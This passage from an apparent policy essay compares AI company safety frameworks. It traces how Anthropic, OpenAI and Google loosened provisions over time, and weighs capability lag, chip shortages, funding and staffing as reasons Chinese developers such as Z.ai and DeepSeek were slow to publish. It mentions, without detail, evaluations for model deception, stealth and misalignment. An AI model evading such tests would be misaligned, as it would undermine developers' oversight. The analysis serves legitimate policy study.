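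A framework's age can also be counted from when the company promised to write one. Naver, G42 and Zhipu all signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Naver published a month later and G42 nine months later, while Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had nothing after two years. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and again that December. Most companies that published did so within a year of the summit, and those that missed that period had not caught up by the end of 2025. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that eventually published a policy, had not signed at Seoul.

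### What the US companies removed

American frameworks lost provisions as they aged, starting well before the retreat on pausing. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold safety margin with a general requirement to estimate how further improvements would affect a model. It explained that the science of testing could not yet support a precise margin. It also lengthened the three-month testing interval, which had forced teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones.

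Anthropic also changed the self-replication threshold to a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would now prompt more testing and faster preparation, instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards as before. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind were not dangerous enough to justify those safeguards.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each new safety level before developing models at the level below. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard. The old promise would have required it to finish defining ASL-4 by then. Anthropic said it made the change because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. That is probably true, but because of the timing, Anthropic never had to show it could meet the commitment.

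The other two companies narrowed their lists. OpenAI's first edition scored persuasion and autonomy alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Version 2 no longer included persuasion or autonomy as tracked risks with High and Critical levels. By version 3.0, Google's framework no longer had a separate autonomy domain and instead addressed AI research and, on an exploratory basis, misalignment.

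Some of these changes were improvements. A precise margin is of little use if nobody can measure it, and Google's stealth threshold is closer to the danger than a general category called autonomy. Overall, though, the US policies have gained procedures, reports and reviewers while losing fixed conditions. A more mature policy is therefore not necessarily stricter, and a non-Western developer that made the same changes could end up with fewer firm promises than Anthropic made in its first edition.

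G42 is the clearest exception in the other direction, since its first edition already had an unconditional pause clause and a yearly outside review. METR and SaferAI advised it, so a company can get much of the experience it lacks from outside advisers. Z.ai had access to similar help by 2026, because its staff were writing a framework for open-weight developers with Concordia AI. Inexperience is therefore a weak reason for having no draft, though it may explain a clumsy first one.

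### The capability gap

A company needs a framework less when its models are far from dangerous. This was a reasonable defence for many Chinese developers in 2023, and it may still be one for G42 and Naver.

Lower capability no longer explains why the strongest Chinese developers lack these provisions, since CAISI's tests put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about six months behind the leading US models overall and about four months behind on cyber tasks.

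These estimates are for the best open-weight model of its time, and most Chinese developers were further behind. The gap can also be larger than average in the abilities that matter for a threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, completed none of the browser attacks in ExploitBench, while the best closed models completed about half. In such skills, a Chinese company could truthfully say it was not yet close.

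Even so, the lag in Chinese models' capability is too short to explain the whole delay. About 39 months passed between Anthropic's first policy and DeepSeek's. If Chinese models had always trailed by six months, and Chinese companies had written their policies at the same level of capability as Anthropic, DeepSeek's would have appeared around March 2024. The lag was probably longer in 2023 than in 2026, but even an 18-month lag would leave 21 months unexplained.

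US developers also wrote their policies before their models were dangerous. Anthropic published the first edition of its policy when its best model was Claude 2, which it believed posed no significant risk of catastrophe. It defined the safeguards for the next level in advance because it thought the next generation of models might need them. A company that trails the leaders can more easily define safeguards in advance, since the leaders' models show which abilities its own are likely to gain within a year.

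A weaker model adds little danger if stronger models are already available and just as easy to misuse. This gives companies that are behind a substantial argument, but closed models protected by a company's filters are harder to misuse than open-weight ones. An open-weight model six months behind can therefore be the most useful one available to an attacker, so the argument is weakest for companies that release open-weight models, which are also the most likely to rely on it.

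Model capability seems to predict what Chinese companies do better than it predicts what they publish. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a staged rollout, then delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 after training it to find software flaws. DeepSeek reserves its strictest rules for models that match the best closed ones. Xiaomeng Lu's view that Chinese officials worried less while Chinese models lagged also fits this pattern. Companies may have taken precautions because their models became more capable, with written policies following later or not at all.

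Among companies that publish frameworks, model capability is a poor predictor of how broad a framework is. G42 has broader provisions than xAI, whose Grok 4 is far more capable than any model that appears to have reached G42's own thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have leading models and detailed policies, but they also started earliest, so we can't separate the effect of capability from that of age in their case.

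### Chips, money and staff

Several people in China's AI industry told Alvin Wang Graylin that US chip controls leave their laboratories with less computing power for safety testing. The supporting evidence in Graylin and colleagues is about the shortage, not its effect on testing. Practitioners described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Companies still train the strongest Chinese models largely on advanced Nvidia-class hardware, which they access through partners abroad. Adapting models to domestic chips also takes engineers' time that could otherwise go to testing.

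None of this measures how much testing the shortage prevents. Graylin gives no figure for the computing power any laboratory devotes to safety, before or after the controls. He also describes the shortage as a managed condition rather than a crisis.

A rough calculation suggests that computing power is not the main obstacle. Anthropic's first policy allowed for about 1% of a model's training cost to draw out its hidden abilities. The largest Chinese training runs use about 2×10²⁵ operations, so one round at that rate would take about 2×10²³, and five rounds would take 10²⁴, or 5% of the original run. This leaves out the computing power needed to run the tests, which can be high for agents that work for hours. A company short of chips would find the total a significant burden but could probably still manage it.

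Expert time may be harder to find. Anthropic expected its strictest pre-release tests, in which world-class specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each subject area. Z.ai reported a safety team of ten or more technical staff. If the team is close to ten, it would struggle to run such tests for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks while also handling the everyday safety of Z.ai's products.

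China has people who can evaluate models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory maintains OpenCompass, an evaluation system that covers hundreds of benchmarks. In the same collection, Paul Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's unreleased model. He also points out that the laboratory trains large models itself, so it could be judging its competitors. A company could still run the laboratory's published tests on its own models, or invite the laboratory to test them.

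The missing provisions also don't fit the pattern a chip shortage would produce. Deception tests need a lot of computing power, yet Chinese researchers have published more on deception than on any other subject. A promise to withhold a dangerous model, a rule about which staff may use it, and a yearly audit need almost no computing power. The framework from NVIDIA, which designs the chips that others are short of, contains five of METR's nine elements, the same number as Naver's.

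A lack of money is a more convincing reason for a company not to commit to pausing. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to stop training. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories earn little at home from text models and assistants, and depend increasingly on customers abroad. A company in that position could lose those customers to a rival during a long pause, and might not have the reserves to survive it. Z.ai therefore has a stronger reason than Google to avoid such a promise.

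When Anthropic weakened its safety pledge in 2026, it cited its competitors' behaviour, not a lack of money. Chinese companies face the same competitive pressure, with many close competitors at home and better-funded ones in the United States. Having older policies and more chips would not remove it.
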